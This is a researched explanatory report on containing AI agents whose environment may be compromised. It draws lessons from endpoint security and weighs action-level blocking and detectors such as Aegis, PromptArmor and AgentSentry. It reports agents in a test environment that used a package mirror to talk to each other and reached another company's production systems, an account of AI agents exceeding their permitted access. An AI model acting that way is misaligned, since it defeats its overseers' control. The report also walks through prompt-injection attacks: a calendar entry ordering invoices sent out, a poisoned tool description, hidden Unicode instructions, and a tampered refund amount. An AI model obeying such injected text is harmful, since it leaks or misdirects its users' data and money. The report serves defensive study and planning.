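# How much to shut off when an AI agent's environment looks compromised

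## What does it mean for an agent's environment to look compromised, and what can be shut off?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer mail, write code and process invoices. These agents read material that strangers wrote and act through software that other firms run, and an attacker can tamper with both. When something looks wrong, the agent's operator (the person or team responsible for it) has to choose whether to shut off one action, one tool, a whole connection to an outside service, or the agent itself. If the operator shuts off too little, the attack can continue by another route, but shutting off too much stops useful work, sometimes because of a false alarm.

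### How an agent works

An agent's model only produces text. At each step it receives a context that contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of every tool it may use, and the results of earlier steps. Its answer may include a tool call, which is a structured request that names one function, such as "send email" or "read file", and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the context for the next step.

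An agent's tools are usually grouped into integrations. An integration is a connection to an outside service, together with its credentials and all the tools that depend on it. A mail integration, for example, might include tools for searching, reading, drafting and sending. A credential is the key, token or account that lets the agent use the service, and revoking it ends that access. Many agents also have a memory that outlasts the session. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes Google's Gemini assistants, in which one model plans a series of tasks and carries them out through sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own tools and handles a service such as Gmail, Calendar or Drive. Short-term memory holds the conversation, and long-term memory holds saved facts about the user.

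A tool call is only a request until the surrounding software runs it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) calls the line between request and execution the execution boundary and argues that enforcement is possible only there. The paper cites a test with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the only safeguard was a prohibition in the prompt, agents made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5 to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced the rate to between 4 and 37%, and a proxy that hid the forbidden tools from the agent reduced it to zero. Switching something off therefore has to mean changing the software around the model, or the service beyond it, rather than just telling the model not to use a tool.

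### An office assistant reads its calendar

For example, an office assistant might have four integrations: mail, calendar, a code repository and a payment service. An employee asks it what is on tomorrow's calendar. One entry looks like a supplier meeting, but its description field contains an instruction to collect this quarter's invoices and send them to an address that nobody at the company has ever written to. The assistant reads the entry, fetches the invoices from the payment service and prepares an email to that address. A monitoring program flags the email before it is sent.

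This is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that the agent then treats as an instruction. The assistant in this example is invented, but researchers have attacked real ones in much the same way. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini assistants by planting instructions in emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The user triggered them by asking an everyday question about mail or meetings, and the results included stolen emails, deleted events and an opened window in the user's flat. Google learned of the findings in February 2025 and responded with extra confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better injection detectors. According to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026), the security company Miggo later found another way to extract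 meeting data from Gemini, through the description field of an invitation, which has since been closed.

Criminals use the technique too. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The senders emailed fake invoices of around $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, and hid invisible instructions in them for any email agent that might read them.

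### The kinds of compromise

Researchers have studied injected text the most. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds concerned what an agent takes in, and under 5% concerned the point where it acts, which is where containment mostly has to work. An alert about injected text usually comes from a program that scans what passes in and out of the model. Microsoft's Defender, for instance, checks some coding agents at three points (the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response) and can block the call or just record it.

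A poisoned tool description needs no message to the user at all. An agent decides how to use a tool by reading the tool's description, so anyone who can edit the description can give the agent orders. Microsoft works through an attack of this kind on a finance team:

1. The team approves an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details.
2. An update to the server leaves the tool's name and summary alone but adds a hidden order to its description. The agent is to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its call, supposedly for fraud detection.
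3. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, and the agent follows the description.
4. The server returns a believable answer and passes the invoice data to the attacker.

Each step is within the agent's normal permissions, and the default settings may not trigger an alert. A better-equipped operator might notice the edited description or a call with more parameters than usual.

When an outside service is hijacked, the attacker controls the service itself or the channel that delivers its software, and hostile data or code arrives over a connection the operator has approved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists a real case in which a destructive instruction got into an official release of the Amazon Q extension through a compromised build credential. The sign of compromise may be in what the service returns, such as a malicious link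 in a tool's response, or it may be very faint. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries describe a hypothetical attacker who takes over one low-risk tool in the workflow of a procurement agent with broad permissions. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and in the logs this looks like a trusted agent's normal activity.

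Someone who steals an agent's credential can use the service directly under the agent's name. The agencies single out keys that never change and keys that several agents share. The alerts for this resemble those for any stolen account. They flag connections from a suspicious address or the anonymising network Tor, or unfamiliar client software. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* warns that its access-anomaly alert may also fire on valid requests that differ enough from the earlier pattern.

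Finally, the machine on which the agent runs may carry malware. In the Mini Shai-Hulud case, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also lists, a malicious package planted persistent hooks in the settings of coding agents and editors. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, lists the signs that endpoint security software looks for: unexpected child processes, attempts to read stored credentials, and connections to domains with poor reputations. This software monitors what runs but not why, so it raises no alarm when an agent deletes the wrong directory during a legitimate task. If an outside provider hosts the agent, the operator has no machine to monitor.

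### Why an alert rarely names its source

An alert is evidence, but not proof, that something is compromised. An alert raised when nothing is compromised is a false positive. How much weight the operator should give an alert depends partly on how often alerts of that type are false positives.

The October invoice campaign used invisible characters to carry instructions for agents. These characters belong to a range of Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, that displays as nothing. Microsoft (2026) wrote a detection signature for that range to find hidden prompt injections in email. The first version fired on the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After tuning, the signature found finance-themed phishing whose senders used the characters to get past mail filters, with a sharp rise in hits on February 9, 2026. An operator who saw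 only the signature's hit could not have told whether the characters came from a flag, a phishing email or instructions for an agent.

Microsoft acknowledges that some of its alerts don't identify where a malicious link came from. When an agent gives a user a malicious link, the link may have come from the agent, the model, the tools or the data the agent can reach. Another alert reports phishing links in a conversation, but doesn't establish whether they came from the application or the user.

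Tracing an injection is separate from detecting one, and *PIShield* (2025) treats it as forensic work that starts after detection. Tracing is hard in agents because a surprising tool call may result from an attack or from a sensible change of plan, and the explanation lies somewhere in a long context. *ActGuard* (2026), which audits calls before they run, retrieves the passages most closely related to the call rather than giving a detector the whole history, where irrelevant text would dilute the injection. It then estimates how strongly each passage pushed the model towards the surprising tool and away from the expected one.

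*PromptLocate* (2025) illustrates how much the detection method matters. The researchers hid injected prompts among reviews that a model was to summarise, then tried to identify the contaminated reviews. A standard detector, applied to each review in turn, had false-positive and false-negative rates between 19% and 82%. Their own method, which adapts the detector and tests reviews in groups, kept both rates at 4% or below. This is a good result, but each review was a separate text with one author, and an agent's context is seldom so clearly divided.

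Some alerts identify the source of the problem. *SafeHarness* (2026) computes a cryptographic signature for every tool description at registration and checks it later. A mismatch means someone has altered that description, and the system blocks the call. The check can't detect a description that was malicious from the start, or a hijacked service whose description hasn't changed.

The office assistant's alert is one of the vaguer ones. An outsider may have sent the invitation, or someone may be using a colleague's stolen account. The calendar service or malware on the assistant's host could be at fault. A new bookkeeper may even have typed a genuine request in an odd place.

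### Containment, and what it leaves behind

Containment means limiting further harm after an alert, before the operator knows the cause or has repaired it. Prevention comes earlier and includes input filters and narrow permissions. Repair comes later, when someone patches the faulty component and restores altered data. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man separates containment from recovery in its guidance, and advises that containment should be reversible and prioritise stopping ongoing harm. Some measures belong to both stages. For example, the centre tells operators to replace credentials to contain tool abuse and again during recovery.

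Blast radius is one of three quantities that matter when comparing containment measures. It is everything a compromise can damage before the operator contains it. The office assistant's blast radius extends well past the calendar because the same model can also reach mail, code and payments. Hossain and colleagues attribute much of agents' insecurity to this kind of coupling, where weak isolation lets a fault in one layer spread to the next.

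Availability is the useful work the system can still do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists typical jobs for a mail and calendar assistant: summarising a project's status from recent emails, telling regular collaborators about a holiday, and answering a message with information from older ones. Shutting off the mail integration stops all three, but if only the "send email" tool is shut off, the assistant can still write the summary and the user can send the other two messages by hand.

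Residual harm is harm that can still occur after a containment measure takes effect. It can come from memory or from channels that stay open. McKerchar points out that a poisoned memory entry loads again in every session. *Subjects, Not Authors* describes a July 2026 incident involving open channels at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in one company's test environment had no direct internet access but could use a package mirror, a local copy of a software library. They used the mirror to communicate with one another, and they reached the other company's production systems through previously unknown vulnerabilities and exposed credentials. Their access had been restricted in advance as a precaution, but a partial shutoff after an alert can leave a similar gap.

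### The levels

Granularity is how much one containment measure shuts off. It has four levels for a single agent and a wider level that covers many agents at once.

| Level | What goes off | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One call, such as the mail to the unknown address | Every tool, including "send email"; all credentials; the agent with its context |
| Tool | One function for all later calls, such as "send email" | The integration's other tools, such as search and draft; its credential |
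| Integration | The connection to one service, with its credentials and all its tools | The other integrations; the agent's context and memory |
| Agent | The whole assistant | Other agents; the outside services; any stolen credential that still works |
| Many agents | All agents of one type, or all in the organisation | People and ordinary software using the same services |

These distinctions are less clear in real products. According to Microsoft, when Defender blocks a tool call by an agent built in Copilot Studio, the agent also stops processing the rest of the request and tells the user why. Reco, a security vendor, notes that disabling an integration at the application level affects everyone who uses it. Revoking only the agent's credential is narrower and usually faster, but cached sessions can stay active if the revocation is incomplete.

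Halting an agent stops all of it, either by pausing it with its state kept or by terminating it. Access controls offer a related choice between disabling and deleting. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, a disabled agent can no longer authenticate but its records remain, while deletion becomes irreversible after 30 days. Administrators create Entra agents from a shared template, or blueprint, and Datadog Security Labs notes that the blueprint defines the credentials for every identity made from it. A stolen credential can therefore affect more agents, but the operator can also shut them all off in one place. A broader policy can refuse access to every agent in the organisation. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends trying the policy in report-only mode first, and warns that features may fail quietly and that teams may respond by building agents under generic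 identities, which are harder to see.

The office assistant's operator faces a different question at each level. If the operator blocks only the one email, will the assistant try again because the instruction is still in its context? If the operator disables "send email", could the invoices leave in a calendar invitation instead? Which integration should the operator cut off, the calendar that carried the instruction, the payment service that supplied the invoices, or the mail service that was the way out? The assistant itself is now tainted, meaning it has read data suspected of being bad, and whatever it produces from that data is tainted too. Is that reason enough to halt it and leave other people's work half done? If colleagues' assistants read the same calendar, should they stop as well, even though none of them has raised an alert?

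## What has endpoint security learned about how much to isolate?

Security teams have long faced a similar choice on ordinary computers. An endpoint is a laptop, desktop or server on an organisation's network. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs a small program, called a sensor, on each endpoint to record which programs start, which files they change and where they connect. The sensor sends these records to a central service, which searches them for signs of an attack. The security team can then respond from a console, with options ranging from locking away one file to cutting the whole machine off the network.

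### The measures, from narrow to broad

Microsoft's Defender products include most of the usual measures. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* and Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describe them.

| Measure | How it works | How the team undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file | The sensor stops the file and locks it away on the same machine | Restore the file from quarantine |
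| Kill a process | The sensor ends a running program | Start the program again, without any unsaved work |
| Block a connection | Every machine with a sensor refuses traffic to and from a suspect address | Undo the block in the console |
| Disable an account | The service that checks logins refuses the account | Re-enable the account |
| Isolate a host | The sensor blocks the machine's network traffic, except to the security service | Release the machine in the console |

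Some of these measures have wider versions. A team can ban a file across the organisation by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. It can also restrict a machine to programs signed with a Microsoft-issued certificate, which blocks malware nobody has identified yet but also blocks a lot of legitimate software.

Disabling an account is complicated because many companies keep linked copies of each account on their own servers and in Microsoft's cloud. ThreatDefence's *Solving AD-Synced Identity Containment Challenge*, a vendor's page, says that disabling the account on the company's servers may leave its cloud sessions running, while disabling only the cloud copy may not last. Defender also has a milder measure that leaves the account working. Machines with a sensor end the user's remote sessions and block the kinds of connection that attackers use to move around a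 network, but let other traffic through. When Defender applies this measure automatically, it expires within five days.

There are two ways to cut off a host. In isolation, the sensor on the suspect machine blocks its traffic. In what Microsoft calls device containment, neighbouring machines block traffic to and from it. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a practitioner's analysis, explains that containment works against a machine that has no sensor, such as an unmanaged printer, but does nothing for a compromised laptop in a café with no protected neighbours. Isolation works in the café, but it needs a functioning sensor. If the laptop is offline, Defender retries for three days and then stops until an administrator repeats the order.

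Either measure can cut off more than the team intended. Isolating a server that hosts virtual machines blocks the traffic of all of them, and containing a router can disconnect the machines behind it. Microsoft warns that machines behind some web proxies may not recover from full isolation, and that a machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN will lose contact with Defender. If an isolated Windows machine stops responding, administrators can download a script that forces its release. A team can avoid some of these problems with selective isolation, which leaves chosen programs and destinations reachable. The team might keep email and chat open so that staff can still talk to the machine's user.

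### NIST's criteria for choosing

NIST, the US standards agency, set out six criteria for choosing a containment strategy in revision 2 of its incident handling guide, SP 800-61, in 2012:

- the potential damage to resources, or theft of them
- the need to preserve evidence
- the availability of services, including those that outsiders use
- the time and resources that the strategy requires
- the strategy's effectiveness, such as whether containment is full or partial
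- the duration of the solution, which might be a workaround for four hours, a workaround for two weeks or a permanent fix

Damage, service availability and effectiveness correspond roughly to blast radius, availability and residual harm. Evidence, effort and duration are easier to forget during an attack. NIST recommends taking a snapshot of a system as soon as anyone suspects an incident, because staff can alter the evidence while they investigate. Containment measures can also destroy evidence. Robert Enderle, a consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), notes that pulling a computer's power plug erases its memory, and pulling its network cable stops a remote security team from seeing what is happening on it. Isolating the computer through the sensor avoids both problems.

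NIST also warns against assuming that a disconnected machine is safe. In its example, a malicious program regularly contacts another machine. When the team disconnects the infected host, the contact fails and the program overwrites or encrypts everything on the disk. Delaying containment is dangerous too. Some organisations let an attacker continue inside a sandbox, a closed environment where staff can watch and collect evidence. NIST advises consulting lawyers before doing this and opposes any other way of letting a known compromise continue, since the attacker could reach more systems and the organisation could be liable for attacks launched from its own.

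The guide has no formula for weighing the criteria against each other, although researchers have built formal cost models for that purpose. NIST advises organisations to do most of the thinking before an incident, by deciding which risks they will accept and then writing a separate strategy for each major type of incident.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide as revision 3. It omits the step-by-step detail because techniques now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed document to cover. Its advice is arranged under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. According to the new version, incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two, whereas recovery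 now often takes weeks or months.

Revision 3 suggests that organisations build their own containment criteria from the type of incident and risk factors such as how critical the affected system is, how far the attack has progressed and how hard recovery would be. Duration remains a factor. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider automatic containment, such as moving a compromised machine to a separate repair network, while also letting staff choose measures manually. AWS's *Containment*, part of its incident response guide for cloud customers, still repeats the older criteria from 2012.

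### How Defender decides to act by itself

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption contains an attack without waiting for a person. According to Microsoft, it first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, to avoid shutting something off because of one suspicious sign. It then works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains those. Microsoft tests new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually.

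Microsoft added automatic host isolation as a preview in May 2026 and has described how it worked during an attack on QNET, a direct-selling business. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows utility to download more code from the attacker's site. Two detectors fired within the same second. Microsoft Defender took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, and another 26 seconds to isolate the machine. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity on it.

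In this case, Defender isolated the machine because the malicious code was already running there and showed no sign of spreading. Disabling the employee's account would have left that code running. In other attacks, the stolen account is the main danger, and isolating one machine doesn't stop an attacker from logging in on another. Microsoft therefore treats the two measures as complementary. The isolation also expires automatically, so a forgotten order can't keep a machine offline indefinitely.

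Microsoft's own figures for Defender are a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions and 99% precision for isolation, where precision is the share of positive verdicts that are correct. At exactly 99%, about one containment action in a hundred would hit something that wasn't compromised. These figures don't measure how many attacks Defender misses. They are also aggregates, and trackr.live notes that the error rate in any one company will depend on what its staff normally do. As of May 2026, Microsoft had not published false-positive rates for the system as a whole.

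### Servers that have to stay on

Some servers are too important to isolate. A domain controller checks logins for a company's Windows network, and if it goes offline, people can't get to their work. Attackers want to control it for the same reason.

When one of such servers tagged as a "critical asset" becomes part of an attack, Defender identifies the server's role and applies a matching policy. The policy blocks only certain network ports (numbered channels for different kinds of traffic), and only in certain directions. Microsoft lists domain controllers among the supported roles, along with the servers that look up network names and assign addresses. The server can keep doing its job while the attacker loses the channels needed to spread. The attacker may still control the server, so this leaves more potential for harm than full isolation, but the rest of the company can keep working.

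The alternative is to exempt important machines altogether, and vendors disagree about this. Microsoft's documentation advises against exclusions because they weaken protection, though a spokesperson told CSO Online that targeted exclusions are better than switching the whole system off. Trend Micro recommends excluding critical endpoints from certain response actions that could obstruct key services. trackr.live suggests that managers outside the security team should help choose which machines to exempt. Its example is a tablet in an operating theatre, where even a 1% chance of error is too high. Role-based blocking seems the better default where it is available, because an exempt machine has no automatic protection and an attacker who finds one can use it.

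Attackers can also use automatic containment to cause damage. CSO Online describes a student paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which Marcio Enriquez simulated an attack across several accounts on a test network he had built with 18 user accounts. Defender's automatic response disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's, and made the domain inaccessible. This was one small test network, and Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, says the danger arises mainly when organisations leave such tools unconfigured. Still, the test shows that correct detection doesn't guarantee a proportionate response. Each account may have looked suspicious enough to disable, but disabling all of them locked out the people who would have had to repair the damage.

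Enriquez also reports a real incident from spring 2025. An employee entered a password on a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The containment worked, but nobody had made it clear to the security analysts that Defender was responsible. They mistook the growing number of restrictions for a spreading attack and called in the organisation's security leadership.

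### One quarantined file

On April 21, 2010, the security company McAfee released a routine update to the virus definitions of its corporate antivirus program. The update caused the program to misidentify svchost.exe, a Windows file that runs many of the system's background services, as a virus and block or quarantine it. The affected computers, most of which ran Windows XP with Service Pack 3, then restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections.

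McAfee soon had a correction, but delivering it was difficult. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) explained that the management console many companies used to distribute updates had helped spread the faulty update, but couldn't reverse it because the broken machines were offline. The usual repair was to start each computer in safe mode, copy the correction onto it, and replace svchost.exe if it was missing. One reader of the post expected to have to walk to 1,000 machines.

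Svensson's *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs* put the number of affected computers in the thousands at least, and possibly the hundreds of thousands. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, even though McAfee estimated that the fault affected less than 1% of its enterprise customers. According to Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout*, the company admitted that it had not tested that version of Windows with the affected version of its program. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reported that the fault apparently also required a scan setting that was off by default.

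Quarantining one file is among the narrowest measures in endpoint security, yet here it disabled whole computers because so much else depended on that file. A team therefore can't reliably predict how much disruption a measure will cause from how narrow it is, unless the team knows what relies on the thing being shut off. The error also destroyed the means of correcting it. Some of Bruneau's readers had limited their exposure. One organisation always sent updates to a test group of machines before the rest. Another reader, whose machines were still working, had told the antivirus program to stop scanning svchost.exe and asked whether that would protect them. Such an exclusion also leaves attackers a file that the program no longer checks.

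The larger CrowdStrike outage, on July 19, 2024, crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to the Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It was caused by a faulty content update, as CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) acknowledges, and not by a decision to contain anything.

### Where agents differ from computers

EDR depends on a machine the defender controls, and an agent often has no machine of its own. If an outside provider hosts the office assistant, its operator can't install a sensor or isolate a host. A coding agent on a developer's laptop is closer to the endpoint case. If the agent's model runs elsewhere, isolating the laptop stops the agent by cutting it off from the model. But isolation won't stop someone who is using copies of the agent's credentials from another computer. For most agents, the nearest equivalent to cutting the network is to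 block tool calls in the software around the model and revoke credentials at each outside service.

Agents also act with valid credentials, which makes alerts about them harder to judge. Defender had distinctive behaviour to detect at QNET, where a Windows utility was fetching code from an attacker's site. But an office assistant that reads invoices and sends an email is doing its normal kind of work with the tools its operator gave it. Microsoft's 99% figure describes detectors trained on years of attacks on computers and accounts, and there is no reason to expect the same accuracy from alerts about agents. Microsoft's own signature for hidden prompt injections at first fired on flag emoji. Automatic isolation is tolerable when nearly every alert is right, but when many are wrong, it interrupts far more useful work for each attack it stops.

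The biggest difference is that text alone can mislead an agent. Malware on a computer is a file or a process, so the sensor can quarantine it, and its hash can identify exact copies on other machines. An attacker can reword an injected instruction in seconds, so blocking the old wording doesn't stop the new one. Deleting the calendar entry doesn't remove it from the context of an assistant that has already read it. Restarting the assistant clears its context, but not what it saved to long-term memory. Reinstalling the model doesn't help either, because the attack never changed it.

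The closer comparison is with an employee's account that someone else may be manipulating. Microsoft has begun to build controls on this basis. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent a risk score and reduces its access as the score rises. Limiting access this way fits agents better than host isolation does, because the operator can control access wherever the agent runs, but it still depends on the score being right.

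### What carries over

NIST's advice to decide in advance applies to agents with little change. An operator can write down, for each kind of compromise, what to shut off first, who may do it and when the measure expires. The expiry matters because an alert about an agent will often turn out to be false, and if nobody removes a temporary block, the loss of availability becomes permanent. The plan should also cover preserving evidence. The assistant's context may be the only record of which text it read before it prepared the email, so the operator should save a copy before clearing it.

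QNET's case suggests working out where the attack can continue before deciding how broad a measure to take. If an outsider planted the instruction in the calendar, revoking the assistant's mail credential blocks only one channel the attack could use and leaves the instruction in place. If someone has stolen the mail credential, they can keep using it after the assistant is halted. An operator who doesn't yet know which has happened may need two narrow measures in different places, much as Defender combines host isolation with measures against the user's account.

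The McAfee failure shows why operators should map dependencies before blocking anything. An agent may need a seemingly minor tool, such as one that looks up customer numbers, for nearly every task. Operators can find these dependencies in past logs, or by running a proposed block in a mode that only records what it would have stopped. They should also check that the controls don't depend on anything being shut off. For instance, if the operator approves the assistant's restart by email, shutting off the mail integration also blocks that approval. In most configurations, machines isolated by Defender avoid this problem because they stay connected to the security service.

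Operators can also apply blocking by role and direction to an agent, by letting an important integration keep reading while stopping it from sending or changing anything. This is easier than it is on a network when the service already offers separate read and write permissions, but it is impossible when one credential covers both and nothing filters the calls between the agent and the service.

The SANS test is more worrying for agents than for computers. Enriquez had to simulate an intrusion across several accounts to trigger Defender's response. An outsider who wants to stop a company's agents might only need to send them emails that look like prompt injections. If each alert automatically halts the agent that raised it, a few hundred messages could shut down every assistant in the company without compromising any of them. Operators can limit this by requiring a person's approval once an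 automatic rule has halted a set number of agents, and by keeping the automatic response to a single suspicious text narrow. The people affected also need to know that the operator's own controls stopped the work, or they may spend the first hour investigating an attack that isn't there.

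## What does blocking a single action stop?

The narrowest containment measure is to refuse one tool call, such as the office assistant's email to the unknown address, and leave everything else running. The software around the model can check each call before running it and refuse a harmful one, whatever led the model to request it.

### How a check intercepts a call

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe an open-source system of this kind. Aegis treats the agent's model as untrusted and puts each tool call through five steps:

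1. A small library inside the agent's software catches any response from the model that contains a tool call. It suspends the call and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway.
2. The gateway extracts every piece of text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it marks the call as suspicious.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as destructive database commands, attempts to read password files, and large amounts of data going to an outside address. The content of the arguments outweighs the tool's name, so a harmless-sounding name doesn't get a dangerous call through.
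4. It tests the call against the operator's own policies. One sample policy forbids any database query that would add, change or delete data.
5. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Low- and medium-risk calls go ahead, calls that violate a policy don't, and the remaining high-risk calls wait for a reviewer.

While a call is on hold, the agent runs no tools and its model receives no new prompts. The reviewer sees the call's full arguments and the reasons for the hold, and has five minutes to decide.

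Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and a prompt injection in the feedback leads the agent to request a database query that also deletes the audit log. Aegis detects the delete command and blocks the call before it reaches the database, whereas ordinary monitoring software would record the deletion afterwards.

In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition that resembled a known attack. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users are unlikely to notice the delay.

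The perfect score is weaker evidence than the speed. Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks from documented techniques and acknowledge that fixed patterns may miss new variants. The harmless calls were mostly database queries, file reads and similar technical work, so the false-positive rate may not apply to an office assistant. For example, Aegis's patterns for personal data include email addresses, which appear in nearly every outgoing email.

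### Why every route has to pass the check

A check limits an effect only if it covers every call that could produce that effect. Security engineers call this complete mediation. If two tools can produce the same effect and the check covers only one, the operator gets a record of refusals, but the agent can still produce the effect with the other tool.

Yuan and colleagues say that Aegis doesn't cover calls made outside the software it monitors. If someone steals the assistant's mail credential and uses it from another computer, the gateway never receives the call. Calls can also bypass the check if a developer adds a tool without connecting it, or if the agent can run arbitrary code. Before relying on blocking single actions, an operator therefore needs a list of everything the agent can affect and the software that carries out each effect.

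### Checking the arguments

Many attacks use the same tool that the user's task requires. *The Devil is in the Context*, a 2026 paper on the varieties of prompt injection, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a report to a supervisor. An injected instruction tells the agent to send it to the attacker as well. The supervisor still receives the report, and a check on tool names would find nothing wrong because the agent used the right tool.

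One solution is to check where the recipient came from, which *SPILLWAY* (2026) does for email addresses, web addresses, account numbers and other targets. If the user named the target, the call can proceed. If the target came from a tool's output, it must have appeared in a field meant for identities, such as a contact's address, rather than in free text, unless a specific delegation rule covers it. An address that appears only in a calendar entry's description would fail. The method assumes the attacker controls text but not the tool itself, so it doesn't protect against a hijacked service that puts false addresses in its identity fields.

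Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, tested attacks that change one detail of a legitimate task in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). They built 90 cases set in offices, software projects and an online marketplace. In one, an agent has to settle a buyer's claim for a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence cites an invented policy that adds $175 for repairs. An agent that accepts this policy uses the correct refund tool and pays the correct recipient, but the amount is $1,074.99.

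Two of the defences they tested compare each call with a plan or policy derived from the user's request. In the runs that the researchers examined closely, these defences blocked 11 of the agents' 173 harmful calls. All 11 blocks came from checks on the calls' arguments rather than on which tool the agent was using. With Progent, one of the two defences, attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 17.0% without a defence. The share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. This benchmark is deliberately hard on such defences because its attacks rarely need an unexpected tool. Still, an operator who relies on a tool policy to stop this kind of tampering would lose about a fifth of the agent's useful work and gain very little protection.

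Stricter argument checks can stop these attacks, but agents then complete fewer harmless tasks. CaMeL tracks the origin of every value and accepts recipients and amounts only from trusted fields. It reduced attack success to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack. *CT0* (2026) found a less extreme trade-off with a guard that inspects both what an agent has read and the changes it proposes. Successful attacks fell from 16 to 4 out of 64, while completed harmless tasks fell from 23 to 13 out of 32.

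Some harm involves no tool call. In another example from *The Devil is in the Context*, an injected instruction makes an agent report an invoice total of $50 when the invoice shows $500. The false figure is in the agent's answer, so a check on tool calls won't detect it.

### Withholding a suspicious tool result

The other narrow measure acts earlier, on what the agent reads. When a detector flags a tool's result, the software can withhold the whole result, remove only the suspicious passage, or end the run. Removing only the passage is attractive because the rest of the result often contains information the task needs.

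With early detectors, this seemed to block too much useful work for the protection it gave. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, gives agents office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and plants injections in the material they read. When *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reran the benchmark's original detector with GPT-4o, agents under attack completed 32% of their tasks, compared with 61% without the detector. The benchmark was part of the problem. Some injections overwrote information the task needed, such as the contents of a bill the user wanted to pay, so agents could not have completed those tasks under any defence.

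Newer methods do much better. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model to check a tool's result for injections and quote any it finds. Ordinary software then finds the quoted passage, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it. The agent receives the rest and continues.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between removing text and ending the run. After a tool returns a result, AgentSentry replays the agent's next decision without running any tools, first with the result as received and then with suspected instructions removed. The user's request stays the same. If the agent stops proposing the call when the instructions are removed, AgentSentry infers that they were causing it. Further replays, which replace the user's request with an audit question, help identify the instructions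 and confirm their influence. AgentSentry then deletes the instructions and lets the agent choose again. The researchers also tested a version that used the same detection method but ended the run at the first alarm.

| Test and response | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor test: no defence | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| PromptArmor test: MELON, which detects an attack and then blocks | 3.2% | 58.6% |
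| PromptArmor test: remove the injected text | 0.1% | 76.4% |
| AgentSentry test: end the run at the alarm | 0% | 55.4% |
| AgentSentry test: remove the instructions and continue | 0% | 92.3% |

The PromptArmor figures come from 629 attack scenarios. Its attack rate counts an attack as successful if any of four attack styles worked in that scenario, while its completion rate averages the four. The AgentSentry figures come from 560 attacked office tasks. Ending the run prevented no more attacks than removing the instructions and left 207 more tasks unfinished. Both versions used the same detection method, so the difference comes from the response.

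The result depends on having a selective detector. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the detector PIGuard with a recent DeepSeek model. PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%, and attacks that AutoDojo adapted to the target still succeeded 8.2% of the time. AgentSentry intervened wrongly in only 2 to 5% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, but its replays increased their average duration from 17 to 38 seconds.

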